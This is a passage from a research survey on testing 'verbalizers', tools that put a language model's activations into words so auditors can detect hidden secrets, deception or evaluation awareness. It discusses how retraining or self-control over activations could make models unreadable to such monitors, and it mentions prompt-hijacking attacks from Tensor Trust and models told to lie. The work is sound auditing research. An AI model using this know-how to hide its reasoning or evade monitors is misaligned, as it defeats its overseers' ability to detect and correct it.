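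Here $h_L$ is the activation at the last layer and $U$ is the model's output step. Because the derivative includes directions that real activations never take, two models with the same outputs can have very different J-lens readings. Mackey and colleagues proved this under some technical conditions and confirmed it in an experiment. They point out that the argument does not apply to the logit lens, linear probes or sparse autoencoders, which use only the values of the activations. Verbalizers also use only these values, so the argument does not apply to them either.

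Anders and colleagues could largely repair manipulated saliency maps by keeping only the directions along the data manifold. When Mackey and colleagues did the same with the J-lens, it performed substantially worse, so some of its usefulness apparently comes from directions off the manifold.

To mislead a verbalizer, retraining would have to change the activations that occur on real data. The layers above would then receive the changed activations, and the model's output would stay the same only if those layers were insensitive to the change. In the proof by Anders and colleagues, the scores stay the same because the added terms are zero on all real data. That reasoning does not apply to a verbalizer, so extending the result would require a separate proof that the output can stay the same.

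Some parts of a network do have room for changes without effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a set of directions $U$ in an activation "causally disconnected" if replacing the activation's component in those directions, $u$, with any other value $u'$ leaves the output unchanged:

$$M_{U \leftarrow u'}(x) = M(x) \quad\text{for all } u' \in U$$

The paper's example comes from inside a layer, where the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix that cancels certain directions. Verbalizers read the residual stream, which all later layers draw on, so a direction there is disconnected only if it affects none of them. The paper also defines "dormant" directions, which have almost no effect at normal values but can have a large one at others. In a test on ordinary prompts, a dormant direction could look disconnected. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), researchers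 have argued that experiments on parts of the residual stream are less likely to be misled by such directions. That makes the missing step less likely to hold for verbalizers, but does not rule it out.

The assumption that real data lie on a manifold is also unproved for activations. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that activations from the first layer onwards have far fewer dimensions than the space they occupy. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) found that the vectors representing individual tokens before the first layer do not fit the assumption. A low estimated dimension is not enough for the theorem of Anders and colleagues, which needs a smooth surface, but Mackey and colleagues describe activations as lying on many pieces that meet at sharp edges.

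Even if both gaps were closed, the result would be weaker than the one for gradients. In Anders and colleagues' example, the bank could hide its use of gender without changing how it used gender. A language model that acts on a secret has to pass it to later layers in a form they can use, so it cannot keep the secret only in directions that don't affect those layers. A verbalizer may still fail to read that form, or may read a layer where the secret isn't present yet.

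## How should a verbalizer be tested before its reports are trusted?

Auditors have no ground truth for what activations represent, so they need to test a verbalizer on cases where they know the right answer or where a false report would be obvious. They can adapt many of the checks that researchers developed for saliency maps.

| Test for a verbalizer | Counterpart for older explanations | Tried on verbalizers? |
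|---|---|---|
| Use activations from a scrambled network or an unrelated text | Randomising the network's weights | Unrelated texts yes, scrambled networks apparently not |
| Compare with a reader that sees only the text | Comparing a map with an edge detector | Yes |
| Run it on a model without the suspected trait | Comparing the original and altered networks | Yes |
| Compare separately trained verbalizers | Comparing attribution methods | In part |
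| Average over samples or tokens | SmoothGrad | Yes |
| Flag activations unlike the training data | Projection onto the data manifold | In part |
| Change the activation and observe the model | Altering the most important pixels | In a few cases |

### Replacing the activation

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights to see whether its saliency maps changed. A verbalizer could be tested the same way, by giving it activations from a scrambled copy of the model it explains. If its descriptions still said, for example, that the model suspected it was being tested, that claim would have to come from the verbalizer itself. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The results could be hard to interpret, because a scrambled network's activations would be very unlike those the verbalizer was trained on.

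A milder control is to use activations from a different real text. AObench, Bauer and colleagues' set of tests for activation oracles, includes a task in which the words are identical but the preceding context differs. An oracle that gives the same answer in both contexts is probably using only the words. In the experiment on missing information, the original oracle nearly always gave the same answer, but Bauer and colleagues report that better training significantly improved performance on their version of the task.

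Passing such a test shows that the description depends on the activation, but the description can still be false. A verbalizer that wrote "baking" for every text about dogs would pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise calls the original checks necessary but not sufficient.

### Comparing with a reader of the text

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether verbalizers help explain odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. They found the causes of the behaviour by editing prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

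Claude Opus 4.8 then received a transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. It did this from the transcript alone, and again with up to five queries to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions for Gemma or Qwen3-8B. In further tests on Gemma with different settings, the tools changed the AUC by −0.012 to +0.004.

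The tools influenced individual predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but the NLA explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that verbalizers do better on models with implanted secrets because a secret word appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out in a description. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so mentioning it tells an auditor little. Some edits may also have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

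Comparing a verbalizer with a text-only reader can also show whether the verbalizer suggests explanations that an auditor would otherwise miss. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 descriptions of the behaviour in four published NLA case studies, including the Russian answers and the rigged calculator, without giving the cause. Both models included the cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have made the causes easier to guess.

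The result of such a comparison depends on which model reads the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test in which Qwen3-8B had to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions than with the text itself for almost all of the 32 question wordings, so the descriptions revealed information that it had but did not report when asked. But Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor who only wanted to know the writer's native language could have asked Opus.

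### Comparing with a model that lacks the trait

A description that mentions deception is informative only if such descriptions are rarer when the model is honest. Torrielli and colleagues compared lying and honest replies from two models. For Llama-3.3-70B, descriptions indicated deception at 4.5% of tokens in lying replies and 0.6% in honest ones. For Gemma-3-27B, the rates were 3.3% and 0.4%.

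The same kind of comparison, here between successful and failed attacks, exposed a misleading result on Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game in which players try to hijack a model with hidden instructions. A judge decided that 68% to 86% of the descriptions showed the model obeying an instruction from its input, but the rate was lower when the attack had succeeded than when it had failed. The game tells the model to guard an access code, so descriptions of a model doing its normal job also counted. An auditor who looked only at successful attacks would have seen what looked like strong evidence of hijacking.

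When a developer has retrained a model, testers can compare the verbalizer's reports on it with reports on the original or other retrained copies. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used this kind of comparison to discover that one NLA named "book" in 40% of its descriptions of models with other secrets. However, a trait that the original model already had won't show up as a difference.

### Comparing separately trained verbalizers

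*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an oracle and an NLA reading the same activation shared only a minority of the concepts they mentioned. Both could still be accurate, because an activation contains far more than one description can cover. Even verbalizers with the same design can differ. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether descriptions reveal that a model has invented a record it could not find, but the results varied so much between training runs with different random seeds that the researchers did not use the test to compare designs.

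Agreement would be strong evidence if the verbalizers made independent mistakes. Suppose that each makes a particular false claim with probability $q$, and that their errors have a correlation of $r$. The probability that both make it is

$$q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

With $q = 1\%$, the probability of a shared false claim is 0.01% if the errors are independent, 0.31% if their correlation is 0.3, and 1% if their correlation is 1. A modest correlation of 0.3 therefore makes a shared false claim about 30 times as likely as it would be with independent errors.

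Different verbalizers may make the same mistakes because they often start as copies of the same model and are trained on the same examples. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes a verbalizer built on Qwen that read Llama's activations about as well as one built on Llama. Using different base models removes one shared source of error, but these two verbalizers were still trained on the same questions and answers.

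### Averaging over samples and tokens

An auditor can generate several answers from the same activation and see how often they agree, much as SmoothGrad averages several saliency maps. Torrielli and colleagues tested this in their study of confidence. They asked each of four oracles the same question 20 times and treated the share of answers that matched the most common one as a probability.

When the oracle had to answer in its own words, this share was the best calibrated of the measures compared, meaning it came closest to the actual rate of correct answers. In one example with the secret word "blue", agreement was 75% for a correct answer and 10% for a wrong one, although the oracle had stated 100% confidence in both. Stated confidence was uninformative for all four oracles. These results come from one game with 20 secret words, so 75% agreement on a claim about a model's motives may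 mean something different.

Averaging does not remove a consistent bias. Score a description as 1 if it makes a certain claim and 0 if it doesn't. For $k$ independent descriptions, the expected squared error of the average score is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

where $b$ is the bias and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score. If a verbalizer wrongly names "book" 40% of the time, $b = 0.4$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.24$. The error is 0.40 with one description and still 0.162 with 100.

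An auditor can also average the activations from neighbouring tokens before generating a description, so that a long transcript needs fewer descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that averaging over more tokens made the Taboo word steadily harder to find, because descriptions name it mainly at the start of the model's turn. But it made an invented record easier to detect, until the average extended beyond the invented passage. The best number of tokens to average therefore depends on what the auditor is looking for, which the auditor may not know.

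### Flagging unfamiliar activations

For verbalizers, warning the auditor when an activation is unlike those in the training data is simpler than projection. The warning can be based on Blasi Núñez and colleagues' measure of how far retraining has moved an activation, or on an NLA's reconstruction error.

On 123 easy competition math problems, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed the activations less accurately overall than a single constant vector would have. This is a strong reason for caution about its descriptions of those problems. The descriptions were not necessarily worthless, however, because after researchers corrected one constant offset, more than three quarters of the reconstructions were more accurate than the constant vector.

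The lack of a warning is weak evidence that a description is true, because the NLA that started with false statements also reconstructed activations well.

### Changing the activation and observing the model

In the rhyming experiment, researchers changed the planned word from "rabbit" to "mouse". This kind of change directly tests how the model uses the information, but it needs a control because almost any disturbance may change the answer.

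Researchers asked Gemma-3-27B for the smallest positive integer $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The right answer is 6, but the model answered 561. The NLA's description mentioned pseudoprimes, composite numbers that pass certain tests for primes, and 561 is a well-known example. The researchers edited the description to state the actual problem, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then answered correctly.

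Across 65 problems, edits based on a description of the model's mistake corrected the model 11 times, and edits taken from a random other problem corrected it 10 times. For most of these problems, then, a corrected answer is poor evidence that the description had found the cause of the mistake.

Another test is to add a known concept to a model's activations and check whether the verbalizer mentions it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports doing this with vectors for 58 concepts, added at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. The NLA mentioned the concepts more reliably when given activations from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, the layer it had trained on. A verbalizer can therefore miss a concept because the concept has faded or changed form by the layer the verbalizer reads. A success shows that the verbalizer can detect a concept added at a given strength, but the model's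 own concepts may be fainter.

Where possible, editing the prompt is simpler and avoids activations that no prompt could produce. Karvonen and colleagues say a complete investigation costs roughly $1 to $2. But they note that there may be no clean prompt edit for the questions where auditors most need a verbalizer, such as whether unspoken evaluation awareness caused a behaviour.

### Benchmarks in 2026

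Researchers published several sets of tests in 2026, but the tests use different models, tasks and judges, and there is no common standard yet. AObench has 11 tasks, including finding secret words, predicting numbers and recognizing when a model is about to change course. Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's overall score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, by changing its training. They recommend reading the answers by hand as well, because automated judges are unreliable on open questions.

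The tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* are closer to an audit. In one, the researchers give Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model gets the last question wrong, the NLA's description has to show whether the mark caused the error. The researchers know whether it did because they also ask the question without the mark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier tested only for a fact about the text, whether the marks pointed to correct answers.

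Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible way to solve a maths problem rose and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. A developer therefore can't rely on the FVE to decide when to stop training, and has to repeat the tests on each new version.

### From single descriptions to a verdict on the model

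An auditor usually reads many descriptions and then has to reach a conclusion about the whole model. The following illustration assumes that the descriptions at different tokens are independent. If a verbalizer names a hidden word at a share $p$ of tokens, the probability that it does so at least once in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

In Torrielli and colleagues' Taboo experiments, the verbalizer named the secret word at about 14% of tokens for the base model with the lowest rate of the four. At that rate, the probability that it names the word at least once in 24 tokens is 97%. But a verbalizer that falsely names the word at 1% of tokens will also name it at least once in 24 tokens for 21% of models with no such word. A false rate of 1% is realistic, since the highest rate for two wrong words together was 1.9%.

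Requiring more mentions reduces the false alarms. The last column assumes that one in 100 audited models hides the word.

| Mentions required in 24 tokens | Flagged if the model hides the word | Flagged if it does not | Share of flagged models that hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97% | 21% | 4% |
| At least 2 | 87% | 2.4% | 27% |
| At least 3 | 67% | 0.2% | 80% |

These figures also hold only if the auditor knows which word to look for. If there were 20 candidate words and the verbalizer falsely named each at 1% of tokens, at least one would turn up in 99% of audits of models with no secret.

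In practice, descriptions of neighbouring tokens are not independent, because the tokens share most of their context. This usually lowers the chance of at least one mention below 97% and makes a false mention more likely to recur, so the second and third rows are too optimistic.

Detecting lies is harder than finding a secret word. At the rates for Llama-3.3-70B, at least one of 24 descriptions would indicate deception for 67% of lying replies and 13% of honest ones. These figures may be too favourable, because 86% of the descriptions that indicated deception came from conversations in which the system prompt had told the model to lie.

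### Models trained to be unreadable

The 14% comes from models that were not rewarded in training for making their activations harder to read. The figure could be lower for other models, just as Grad-CAM was less accurate on the networks that Heo and colleagues retrained than on ordinary networks.

If training lowered the rate at which descriptions mention the word from 14% to 1%, the chance of at least one mention in 24 descriptions, one per token, would fall from 97% to 21%. That is the same chance as for a model with no secret, so the verbalizer would provide no evidence either way. At a rate of 14%, 24 descriptions without the word are about 29 times as likely from a model without the secret as from one with it, but at 1% they are equally likely from both. The auditor could not tell from the descriptions which rate applied.

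A developer could measure the rate on models whose training did affect how readable they are, but the result would again hold only for that kind of training. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* that most of the language models they tested have some control over their own activations. They recommend that developers and evaluators track this ability in future models.
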